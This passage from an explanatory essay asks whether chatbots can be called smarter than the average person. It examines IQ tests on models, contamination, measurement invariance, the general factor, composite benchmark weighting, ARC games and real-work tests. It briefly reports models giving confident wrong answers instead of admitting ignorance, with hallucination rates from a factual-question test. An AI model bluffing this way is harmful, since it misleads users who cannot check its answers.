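| o3 | 136 | 116 | 20 |
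| o1 Pro, from descriptions | 122 | 107 | 15 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 106 | 97 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 145 | 136 | 9 |
| o1 Pro, from images | 86 | 97 | −11 |

The model did better on the public questions in five of the six rows, as we would expect from contamination. But the unpublished questions may also be harder. In the last row, o1 Pro worked from images and did worse on the public questions. Contamination can't explain that result, so the two sets must differ in some other way too.

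To separate the effect of difficulty from that of contamination, a tester could give both sets to people who have seen neither. If those people also scored 12 points lower on the unpublished set, then difficulty would account for 12 points of o3's 20-point drop, leaving about 8 that contamination could explain. Without the human scores, the tester couldn't tell whether contamination caused most of the drop or hardly any of it.

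Human results on the unpublished test would also show what a score of 136 means. An IQ scale needs a norming sample, and a new set of questions needs its own, even if it resembles an existing test. CryptoSlate notes that Tracking AI scores both tests against a human mean of 100, but criticizes the lack of information about how the site converts answers into IQ points. It also reports that the site gives no margin of error for its averages of seven runs.

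Keeping questions secret also has limits. A model that has never seen a particular puzzle may still have trained on thousands of the same type, and Tracking AI acknowledges that its precautions don't rule this out. Each test also sends the questions to the companies' servers, so they stay secret only if the companies don't train on them. Even so, the score of 136 on the secret questions is better evidence of reasoning than the 151, because it is much less likely to come from memorized answers.

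### An IQ score without an IQ test

The website AI IQ assigns IQs to more than 50 models without giving any of them an IQ test. Ryan Shea, the entrepreneur who created it, starts from published results on 12 benchmarks. VentureBeat described the method in May 2026. Shea sorts the benchmarks into four groups: abstract puzzles, mathematics, programming and academic questions. For each benchmark, a "hand-calibrated" curve turns the raw score into an IQ. The final figure is the plain average of the four groups:

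IQ = ¼ (abstract + mathematical + programming + academic)

A model with scores of 140, 138, 134 and 132 would get 136, about the same as GPT-5.5 at the time. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 132 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 131.

Shea built in some protection against inflated scores. Benchmarks that are easy or especially open to contamination have lower ceilings, so a perfect result on one adds less. A model needs results in at least two of the four groups, and missing results lower its score. These are sensible rules for ranking models against each other.

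AI IQ's scale isn't based on people's results. On a normed test, 100 is the average score of the people who took it. No representative sample of adults has attempted FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Shea uses as a benchmark, and most adults would probably solve none of them. The curves therefore express a judgment about how a person with a given IQ would do. Critics on social media complained that the site doesn't fully explain how Shea made or checked the curves. VentureBeat replies that AI IQ lists its benchmarks and shows the shape of each curve, but concedes that it doesn't publish the raw data or the exact formulas. Without these, an outsider can't tell whether a score of 136 should have been 126.

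A difference of about ten points matters near the top of the scale. In the same spring, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 131 on AI IQ and 141 on Tracking AI's public test. One person in 52 scores at least 131, while one in 319 scores at least 141. Other critics object to giving any single score to a system whose abilities are so uneven, a problem that affects every composite score.

### Verbal, numerical and visual questions

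A test with several kinds of question shows some of that unevenness. Abdelkarim, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro, a 14-section test with verbal, numerical and visual parts. Their study, *Evaluating the Intelligence of large language models*, appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior: Artificial Humans* and drew press attention in 2026.

*Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the smallest models scored between 89 and 110 overall, and the largest between 111 and 131. GPT-4 answered 79% of the verbal questions correctly but only 53% of the numerical ones. The best models had an estimated IQ of about 125 on text (95th percentile) and 103 on visual questions (58th percentile). All of the models scored zero on counting shapes hidden in an overlapping figure, and none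 got more than 20% of the missing-number puzzles right.

On this evidence, a top model of that generation was well ahead of the average person with words and barely ahead with pictures. The result no longer describes current models, since GPT-6 Astra solves all of Mensa Norway's visual puzzles. The human side of the comparison is even older, because it comes from a self-scoring test from 1996. The test's contents have therefore had decades to spread. Average raw scores on IQ tests also rose in many countries during the twentieth century, so old norms can make a new test-taker look better than current norms would.

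Instructions also changed the score. Microsoft's Bing Chat offered "creative", "precise" and "balanced" modes, which ran the same model with different hidden instructions. The creative mode scored up to 132, and the balanced mode scored lowest. Telling a person to be creative would not normally change their IQ score.

The professional tests, which have the best norms, are the hardest to give to a chatbot. *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024) describes an attempt to give models the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, which psychologists usually administer in person with cards and other materials. The researchers rewrote the verbal and memory tasks as text prompts for all the models, and gave the perceptual tasks only to models that accept images. They could not calculate a full-scale IQ for any model, because that score also requires the processing-speed tasks.

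A Finnish psychologist had run into the same obstacle in March 2023. According to 网易, ChatGPT scored a verbal IQ of 155 on the Wechsler test but could not take the nonverbal part. It also failed a riddle that asks for the first name of the father of Sebastian's children. Most people who understand the question can answer "Sebastian", whatever their vocabulary.

Between 2023 and 2024, versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 received a verbal IQ of 155 on the Wechsler test, a score of 85 on Mensa Norway, and a score of about 75 from AI IQ (for GPT-4-turbo). Differences between versions and scoring methods explain some of that range. But a person who takes several well-normed tests rarely gets results 80 points apart, because abilities that are separate in principle are usually correlated in people, and an IQ score relies on that correlation.

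### What the score measures in a machine

A test has construct validity if it measures the trait its makers say it measures. A tester can give an IQ test to almost anything that produces answers, including a search engine, and get a score. In *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) compare this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a value, but the robot has no pulse, so the value doesn't mean what it would for a person.

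Their argument concerns the link between a score and the trait behind it. A simple version of that link is:

X = a + b·t + error

Here X is the score and t is the person's level of the trait, in standard deviations above or below the population average. The constant a is the expected score of a person with an average level (t = 0). The slope b, which psychologists call the loading, is how much the score rises when the trait rises by one standard deviation. The error covers luck and everything else that affects the answer.

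Test makers estimate a and b from people. Suppose they find a = 10 and b = 10. A person who scores 30 then has an estimated t of 2, because 30 = 10 + 10 × 2, and an IQ of 130. Suppose a chatbot also scores 30, but a is 25 for chatbots because something other than the trait adds 15 points. Then 30 = 25 + 10 × 0.5, so t is 0.5, and the chatbot has as much of the trait as a person with an IQ of about 108. A tester who looked up its score in the human norms would wrongly report an IQ of 130.

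The slope b can differ too. If b were 20 for chatbots and a were still 10, a score of 30 would mean t = 1. If b were zero, the score would not depend on the trait.

Measurement invariance is the condition that rules these cases out. It requires that members of two groups with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of scores:

F(X | t, group) = F(X | t)

In the simple equation, a, b and the spread of the errors must be the same for people and chatbots. Contamination violates this condition because recognizing a question raises the score without changing t. Long practice on one type of puzzle could also raise the score without changing t, as could a description that points out the pattern.

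The Mensa puzzles give a small hint that the condition may fail. The test's makers arranged the questions in order of increasing difficulty, yet 网易 reports that five models on Tracking AI's list solved the last one, number 35, while only two solved number 33. If people do find number 35 harder, the two puzzles don't relate to ability in the same way in models as in people. But these counts are very small, and we would need human success rates for each puzzle to check whether people find number 35 harder.

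Sühr and colleagues ran a full check on a personality questionnaire. One item, meant to reflect a trait called open-mindedness, asks people whether they are inventive and find clever ways to do things. Among 470 people, the item's loading was 0.60, so the trait explained 36% (0.60 squared) of the differences in their answers. When the researchers gave the questionnaire to GPT-4 a hundred times, the loading was 0.25, and the trait explained about 6% of the differences.

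This shows that a question can lose its meaning when a tester gives it to a model instead of a person, but it is not direct evidence about IQ puzzles. Solving a puzzle that has a correct answer is a different task from describing one's own personality. A hundred runs of one model are also an odd substitute for a hundred people, and the researchers call that choice disputable. The burden of proof still falls on whoever reads a chatbot's IQ as a human trait, because a score supplies only X, and the conclusion also needs a and b for chatbots.

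### General intelligence and the missing population

Estimating a and b requires many test-takers, and so does identifying general intelligence. People with large vocabularies also tend to be better than average at puzzles, arithmetic and remembering lists of numbers. The average correlation between tests of these kinds of abilities is about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few common sources behind many correlations, usually yields one large factor that accounts for 40% to 50% of the differences in people's scores. Psychologists call it the general factor, or g.

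One test-taker's results can't reveal g, because g describes how people's differences on one test relate to their differences on others. A person who scores 130 on both vocabulary and puzzles might have one general ability or two unrelated ones. The only way to tell is to compare people and see whether those who are better at one are usually better at the other. Likewise, a chatbot's high scores on twenty tests don't show whether it has one general ability or many unrelated ones.

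A 25-minute test of visual patterns can estimate a person's overall IQ because performance on such puzzles is closely related to g. Someone who does well on them will probably do well on tasks the test leaves out. For chatbots, researchers have to establish separately that puzzle scores predict performance on other tasks.

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) made an early attempt by treating models as the population. They collected results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share them, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They compared these models' scores on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialized knowledge.

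A model that did better on one of these tests was very likely to do better on the others. All the correlations were positive, averaging 0.73. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the differences between models, more than it usually does in people.

Some of that strength comes from the choice of tests. Nine of the 12 used questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice test with the crowd-worker and expert baselines, and none tested spatial ability. Many had hundreds of questions, which reduces the effect of chance and raises correlations. When Ilić and Gignac used only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. In people, verbal tests alone correlate with each other at 0.55 to 0.60, so the narrow selection probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

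Based on the theory, the researchers expected four separate abilities beneath the general factor, but a statistical model with that structure produced impossible values. They settled on a general factor plus a single factor for knowledge and reading, and adjusted this model after seeing the data to make it fit. The lowest correlation, 0.35, was between two sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics exam, while tests of history and ethics correlated at 0.94 or above. The categories used for human abilities don't seem to fit these models' abilities very well.

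Another, simpler explanation for a general factor in models is that larger models with more training tend to be better at everything, much as a student who has covered more of the syllabus does better in every subject without being a faster learner. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Sühr and colleagues similarly object that scores on different benchmarks may correlate because they all reflect how much computing power went into training. They also point out that many models on Hugging Face derive from a few originals, so the 591 models are not all independent cases.

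Ilić and Gignac call the factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement. Their study also does not address how models compare with people. A general factor describes how models differ from one another, and it could be just as strong if every model did worse than the average adult. To connect this factor to human g, researchers would have to give people and many models the same varied tests, estimate the loadings in both groups and compare them.

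### Prediction without the human trait

A defender of IQ scores can accept all of this and still find them useful. Someone choosing a chatbot wants to know which one will do better work, and a test can predict that even if it measures something other than human intelligence. Abdelkarim and colleagues value IQ tests because they are standardized and allow comparison with people, which lets researchers track models over time.

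Sühr and colleagues agree that benchmarks can rank models. In a well-known case, researchers rebuilt two image-recognition tests with new pictures, and the models' accuracy changed considerably but their ranking stayed the same. However, this stability depends on the models having trained on the same data, which people and chatbots never have. A test that ranks chatbots reliably may therefore be of little use for predicting how they compare with people on another task.

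Evidence for the reply would have to come from tasks outside the test. A researcher would choose those tasks in advance, give them to many models and see whether the models with higher IQ scores did better. The scores should also predict more than a model's size and release date do. Newer models are better at most things, so almost any test would appear to predict their performance.

Testing whether a chatbot is smarter than the average person requires testing both people and chatbots in the same study. Suppose people with an IQ of 100 average 50 correct answers out of 100 on a new task, and each additional 10 IQ points goes with 4 more correct answers. People with an IQ of 130 would average 62. If chatbots that score 130 on the IQ test also average about 62, the score can be used to compare chatbots with people on that task. If chatbots with scores of 120, 130 and 140 average 31, 35 and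 39, the score still predicts which chatbot will do better. But a user who took 130 to mean "better than 97.7% of people" would be choosing a chatbot that does worse on the task than the average person.

Adding up correct answers, as Mensa Norway does, gives no such prediction by itself. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) recommends item response theory, which calculates the chance of a correct answer from the test-taker's ability t and the question's difficulty d. In its simplest form:

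P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(t − d))

A test-taker with t = 1 should solve 73% of questions with d = 0 and 27% of questions with d = 2. A tester can estimate t from one set of questions, predict the results on another and count how often the predictions are right. If difficulties estimated from people predict chatbots' results badly, comparing chatbots with people on that scale won't work.

Professional exams show why the prediction needs checking for chatbots even when it works well for people. GPT-4's bar exam result attracted wide media attention, and Sühr and colleagues warn that such results encourage misplaced trust. They mention a US judge in Wyoming who sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that an AI system had made up. A bar exam doesn't need to test whether candidates invent court cases, because people who know enough law to pass rarely do so by accident, but a chatbot with that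 knowledge still can.

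## Combining many tests into a verdict on general ability

A chatbot that passes the bar exam may lack abilities that nearly every human lawyer has. To judge its general ability, a tester therefore has to measure many skills separately and then decide how to combine the results.

### What a collection has to cover

The best-known collections of tests leave out much of what people do with their minds. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its Intelligence Index around nine tests in four equally weighted groups: knowledge work, coding, science and "General". The two tests in the General group both require written answers to hard questions. The company's methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, describes the index as primarily text-based and in English. The index doesn't test whether a model can follow a film or remember yesterday's conversation.

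Companies also choose questions to separate one model from another. For its physics test, Artificial Analysis started with 70 research-level questions and removed the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. This is sensible for ranking models, but the resulting score doesn't measure how models compare with the average adult, who would probably solve none of the 70.

Another composite, GDPx, deliberately leaves out government and real estate. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) explain that it covers fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, where they expect the best models to matter most. That selection suits their purpose, but a high total on GDPx isn't evidence of general ability in the everyday sense.

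The choice of tests can also change the size of a lead. On the previous version of the Intelligence Index, the top model led the best open-weight model (one the public can download) by 3 points. On the new version, the gap is 12 points.

To support a claim about general ability, a collection of tests needs tasks that nearly everyone finds easy as well as tasks that experts find hard, because a chatbot can only fall below the average adult on things the average adult can do. The collection also needs tasks unlike those in the model's training, and a rule for combining the results that nobody changes after seeing them. Comparing the chatbot's total with the average person's requires human scores on every part.

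### Ten abilities of a well-educated adult

A broad list of abilities to test can come from research on human intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper starts from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sorts human mental abilities into broad groups and narrower skills, based on more than a century of statistical work on how people's test scores correlate. Most major intelligence tests now follow this theory.

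The paper turns the theory into ten abilities worth 10 points each. A system that can do everything on the list scores 100%.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra, geometry and calculus | 4 | 10 |
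| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film after watching it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address that someone mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses of a pencil; answer factual questions without inventing things | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Say which flat pattern can't fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
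| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. All 4 of its points for retrieval came from producing ideas fluently, and it got none of the 4 points for avoiding invented facts.

A score of 100% describes someone who has mastered everything tested, so GPT-5's total of 57% doesn't mean that it outperformed 57% of people or that it has 57% of an average person's intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a college degree is not enough to score 100%. Most adults have forgotten calculus or never learned it, so the average adult would also score below 100%. The paper gives totals for two models but not for any people, so we can't tell whether the average adult would score above or below 57%.

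Two graders could also reach different totals, because the paper describes tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions and invites people to judge the systems for themselves. The lack of fixed questions does make the test harder to train for, since developers can't collect them in advance. GPT-5 is also several versions behind OpenAI's current models, so its total doesn't describe them.

Under this definition, a high total isn't enough. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, points out that the definition requires parity with the well-educated adult across the whole profile, so the systems tested in 2025 did not pass. The paper also distinguishes the theory, which psychologists developed without any verdict on AI in mind, from its application. People who adapt the tests, set the weights and choose the pass mark do have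 a verdict in mind, and they should disclose those choices.

### How weights can decide the verdict

GPT-5's total score depends heavily on how the abilities are weighted. It scored 36 out of 40 points (90%) on the first four abilities in the table and 21 out of 60 (35%) on the other six. With equal weights, its total is 57%. If the first four abilities counted for 80% of the total, it would be 79%. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, but they acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable.

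Weights can also move a chatbot from one side of the average person to the other. Take an invented chatbot and five abilities that a tester has measured in a representative sample of adults. The chatbot's z-scores, its distances from the human average in standard deviations, are:

+2, +2, +2, −0.5, −2.5

Suppose any two of these abilities have a correlation of 0.5 among people, close to what psychologists usually find. To get an IQ-style score, the tester adds up the weighted z-scores and divides by the standard deviation of that sum among people:

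composite z = Σwz / √(Σw² + 0.5 × [(Σw)² − Σw²])

Here w is the weight of each ability. The part under the root is the variance of people's weighted sums. It includes the second term because people who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in the others, which spreads their sums further apart.

With equal weights, every w is 1:

1. The sum of the z-scores is 2 + 2 + 2 − 0.5 − 2.5 = 3.
2. The variance is 5 + 0.5 × (25 − 5) = 15, so the standard deviation is 3.87.
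3. The composite z is 3 / 3.87 = 0.77, and the IQ equivalent is 100 + 15 × 0.77, or about 112.

Now the tester triples the weight of the last two abilities, so the weights are 1, 1, 1, 3 and 3:

1. The weighted sum is 2 + 2 + 2 − 1.5 − 7.5 = −3.
2. The squared weights add up to 21 and the weights to 9, so the variance is 21 + 0.5 × (81 − 21) = 51, and the standard deviation is 7.14.
3. The composite z is −3 / 7.14 = −0.42, and the IQ equivalent is about 94.

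The first version puts the chatbot ahead of about 78% of people, and the second puts it ahead of about 34%. Doubling the last two weights instead of tripling them gives a score of exactly 100. All three weightings are mathematically valid. A tester who thinks all five abilities matter equally will choose the first, while one who thinks the last two are essential for everyday life may choose the second.

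An average z-score of 0.6 across the five tests corresponds to an IQ of 112. Testers could easily report 109 by mistake if they treat the average like a score on a single test. People's averages over five tests vary less than their scores on one test, so fewer people reach an average of 0.6 than reach 0.6 on a single test.

The weights hardly matter for a person with an even profile. Someone with z-scores of 1.0, 0.8, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.1 gets a composite score of 119 under both schemes. Makers of IQ tests can therefore disagree about weights without changing most people's results by much. But a tester who reports a composite score for a chatbot has to say which weights produced it and whether other reasonable weights would reverse the verdict.

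### A profile in place of a total

In Google DeepMind's framework, Burnell and colleagues propose a cognitive profile, which shows the percentage of people a system outperforms on each ability. The profile has no total score, so nobody has to choose weights. Our invented chatbot would outperform 97.7% of people on three abilities, 31% on the fourth and 0.6% on the fifth. People could then check the abilities they need and see that the chatbot is excellent at the first three but worse than nearly everyone at the fifth.

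Their list has eight basic abilities:

- Perception: taking in and processing information from the senses.
- Generation: producing speech, text, movements or actions on a computer.
- Attention: focusing on what matters for the task.
- Learning: acquiring new knowledge and skills.
- Memory: storing and retrieving information over time.
- Reasoning: drawing valid conclusions.
- Metacognition: monitoring and controlling one's own thinking.
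- Executive functions: planning, holding back impulses and switching between ways of thinking.

Two more abilities combine these. Problem solving means finding solutions in a particular field, and social cognition means interpreting social information and responding appropriately.

Choosing which abilities to test is already a form of weighting, and the lists by Hendrycks and colleagues and by DeepMind weight them differently. Three of the ten abilities on the Hendrycks list are general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, which people mostly learn at school and language models are good at. On DeepMind's list, knowledge of the world is only a part of memory. Understanding what other people think is worth 2 points out of 100 on the Hendrycks list, but it is part of one of DeepMind's ten main abilities. Speed is one of the ten abilities on the Hendrycks list, while DeepMind wants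 testers to measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and networks. A chatbot could pass the median on all ten abilities on one list but not on the other.

DeepMind also sets conditions for the tests. Each ability needs several tasks in different formats, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower the score. The questions should be private, and an independent party should check the questions and the results. Testers should also repeat tasks, since a model's results can differ greatly from one attempt to the next.

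These conditions are hard to meet, and some abilities on the list lack suitable tests. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They also say that earlier efforts, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, lack robust comparisons with people. Their own framework doesn't yet provide such comparisons either. When they published it, it included profiles only of hypothetical systems, and they had not used it to measure average people or chatbots.

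Turning a profile of ten percentiles into a yes or no on "smarter than the average person" takes a further rule, such as requiring the system to pass the median on every ability. That rule is strict, because it would fail a system that beat 99% of people on nine abilities and 49% on the tenth.

### Learning new skills efficiently

François Chollet objects to adding up skills at all. His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* argues that a score on a task measures skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its experience and built-in knowledge into skill at tasks it wasn't prepared for. If one player wins 90% of games after 20 games of practice and another wins 95% after two million, the second is more skilled, but the first learned far more efficiently.

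The ARC tests are meant to measure general ability. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which consist of visual puzzles, the test-taker has to infer a rule from a few solved examples and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. ARC Prize, the organization behind the tests, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

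The statement "humans score 100%" on a test can be true even when no individual does. The organization behind ARC-AGI-2 tested more than 400 people before the launch in 2025. It kept only tasks that at least two people had solved within two attempts, but the average participant solved only about 60%. Both figures can be true because different people solve different tasks. If ten people each have an independent 60% chance of solving a task, there is a 99.8% chance that at least two of them will solve it. The 100% figure shows that the tasks are possible for people, but 60% is the figure to compare with a chatbot's score if the claim is about a typical participant.

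The same distinction applies to ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize writes that humans can solve 100% of the games, which again describes what is possible. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. This is one of the few results in the debate that compare a leading model with the middle of a human group on an unfamiliar task. The median participant isn't necessarily the median adult, but this comparison tests the claim much more directly than a comparison with experts.

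Astra's overall score depended on the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. With ARC Prize's standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and it scored 62.7%. With a second harness that preserved its earlier reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9%, and the run cost $19,000 instead of $26,000. The news article *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the score to the software, but a person playing the game also remembers their earlier reasoning, and Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. If the product people use preserves reasoning in the same way, 99.9% is the relevant score for it.

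Scores have risen further since. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the harness that preserves reasoning. On ARC-AGI-2, the winner of the 2026 competition scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner and 60% for the average human participant. But the competition entries are programs built for the contest, not chatbots, so the Astra results are the relevant ones for a claim about chatbots.

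By Chollet's definition, these results are stronger evidence of intelligence than a high exam score, because the games were new to the model. But they don't establish that it generally learns as efficiently as a person. Counting actions measures efficiency within a game but ignores the model's enormous amount of prior training. The games also cover only one kind of learning, over a short time, with clear rules. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result "great and impressive" but not proof of AGI, and expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

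### Results at the end of 2026

Marcus's expectation soon got some support. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether models could do its own staff's work. The first round, in October, covered six models and 11 tasks, which ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the scoring rubric. In a smaller attempt in February, AI had failed every task.

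Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met Epoch's standard for its employees. Two of the six, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had the highest scores on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, so a top composite score did not mean that a model could replace an employee.

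The standard in this test is what Epoch expects of people it has hired for the job. No average person took part, and most adults would probably also fail to plan a research project to that standard. The result is evidence against the claim that these models match skilled office workers at everything they do, but not against the claim that they are smarter than the average person.

Hong and colleagues give some reasons why models look better on benchmarks than in real work. Testers often calibrate benchmarks to show progress over earlier models rather than to match human performance, and they prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train for the test. Epoch's tasks require a model to find the context itself and use several tools.

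Another weakness is that some models often give a wrong answer when they don't know something, instead of saying so. Artificial Analysis tests for this with AA-Omniscience, a set of 3,000 factual questions. It measures accuracy separately from what it calls the hallucination rate, which is the share of a model's responses, excluding correct ones, that are wrong answers rather than admissions that it doesn't know. In autumn 2026 the company reported a hallucination rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, both at maximum effort, but 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

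Suppose two models each answer 1,800 of the 3,000 questions correctly. Of the other 1,200, a model with a 59% rate would answer 708 wrongly, and one with a 4% rate would answer 48 wrongly. Both models know the same amount, but a user who can't check the answers would be far safer with the second.

A composite score can hide such a difference. The hallucination rate determines only 5% of the Intelligence Index, so cutting it from 59% to 4% would add 2.75 points to a model's total. At three times the weight, the same cut would add 8.25 points. Since the top two models were 1 point apart in October, either gain could decide which model comes first. No comparable human figure exists. People also guess and misremember, but finding out whether the average adult would bluff more or less often than GPT-6.2 Astra would require giving adults the same questions and the same chance to decline.

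Of the three, METR's results favor AI the most. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November that, on a new set of harder tasks, the best public models have a 50% chance of completing work that takes skilled people up to 27 hours. This time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimization tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

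If people differ on the new tasks by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler found, a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. METR didn't measure average adults, but there is little doubt that the model would outperform them on this kind of work, even at the low end of that range.

The models did badly on some tasks in the same update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is probably because of how developers train them. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, works best where a computer can check the answers automatically, as in mathematics and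 programming. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success takes months to show.

Models also differ from one another in their strengths. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on the mathematics version of Epoch's index, a record at the time, and 164 on the software version, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Six models held first place on at least one of the nine tests in the Intelligence Index. These are small differences between systems that are all very good. The large gaps are between checkable tasks and tasks that need judgment or lasting memory.

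Even the size of a lead on a composite is hard to interpret. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on Epoch's index in November, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no available measure of AI ability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does. If Lewis is right, we can say that 174 is better than 166, but not whether that gain is bigger than the gain from 158 to 166. A z-score against people avoids part of this problem because it reflects how many people do better or worse, but Epoch's index has no human scale.

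### Whether one number can carry over to machines

All these difficulties would matter less if a single score predicted other abilities, including untested ones. For people, it does so fairly well. If two abilities have a correlation of 0.5, people who score two standard deviations above average on one will on average score one standard deviation above average on the other, and about 88% of them will be above average on it.

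The number also doesn't depend much on who built the test. Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that independently constructed sets of tests give general factors that correlate above 0.95 with each other, and that the general factor, g, predicts job performance and educational attainment. Employers and schools have practical reasons to use such a number, and it would be useful to have one for chatbots.

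Models' scores on different tests also correlate, so the case for general ability seems to apply to them too, though the pattern may be weakening. On eight benchmarks, Krakauer found an average correlation of 0.82, higher than is usual for people. On four tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, one common factor explained 92% of the differences among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among models from late 2024 and 2025, when developers had begun to train models specifically for reasoning. The 64% figure comes from four models, and Krakauer treats it as provisional. A factor that explains 64% would still be strong by human standards.

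Like the factor that Ilić and Gignac found, this one only describes how models differ from each other. We can't use it to predict that a model ahead of 98% of people in mathematics is also ahead of most people at remembering a conversation. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing new memories. A test on which every model scores zero has no correlation with any other test, so it drops out of the analysis and the general factor looks just as strong.

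Melanie Mitchell, a scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, makes a related argument in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026). In people, one skill can often predict similar skills. AI systems, she writes, can do very well on one problem and fail on another that looks almost the same to us, an uneven pattern that researchers call "jagged". Her example is a word problem about a boy who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". Their size doesn't matter, so the answer is 190. Researchers at Apple found that every model they tested did substantially worse when they added irrelevant details like this.

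Those models are now old, and current ones may handle such problems, but Mitchell's argument doesn't depend on that particular failure. We can usually assume that a person who solves hard word problems can also ignore an irrelevant detail. With a chatbot, somebody has to test this in each new version. The results from METR and Epoch also support Mitchell's argument, since a person who could finish more than a day of skilled programming, as a model can, would probably have at least some useful ideas for a new test.

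A defender of chatbots can correctly reply that human abilities are uneven too, which people who judge AI sometimes forget. If five abilities all correlate with each other at 0.5, the average gap between a person's best and worst is about 25 IQ points. Plenty of good mathematicians can't remember names, and we don't say they lack general intelligence. Illness and injury can produce much bigger gaps. Henry Molaison, a US patient who lost the ability to form lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953, still scored 112 on an IQ test afterwards.

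The reply works against anyone who demands that a chatbot be equally good at everything before calling it intelligent, since the average person wouldn't meet that demand. It is a weaker defense of the single number, because the size of the gaps matters. The invented chatbot with the five z-scores has a gap of 4.5 standard deviations, or about 68 IQ points, between its best and worst abilities. Only about one person in 15,000 would have a gap that large. A psychologist would not rely on such a person's total score either, and Molaison's doctors could not tell from his score of 112 whether he could live on his own. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same comparison for AI, warning that a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the separate scores along with the total.

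## Judging intelligence from conversation

Most people who call a chatbot smart have talked to it and been impressed, but have never seen its scores on ten separate abilities. Alan Turing based a formal test on that kind of judgment in 1950. In 2026, four researchers argued in *Nature* that conversation and other behavior are enough to credit current models with general intelligence.

### Turing's imitation game

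In Turing's game, a judge exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine. Both try to convince the judge that they are human, and the judge decides which one is. The machine passes if judges can't reliably identify the person. Judges who can't tell the two apart will be right half the time by luck, so a machine passes if judges pick it as the human in about 50% of games or more.

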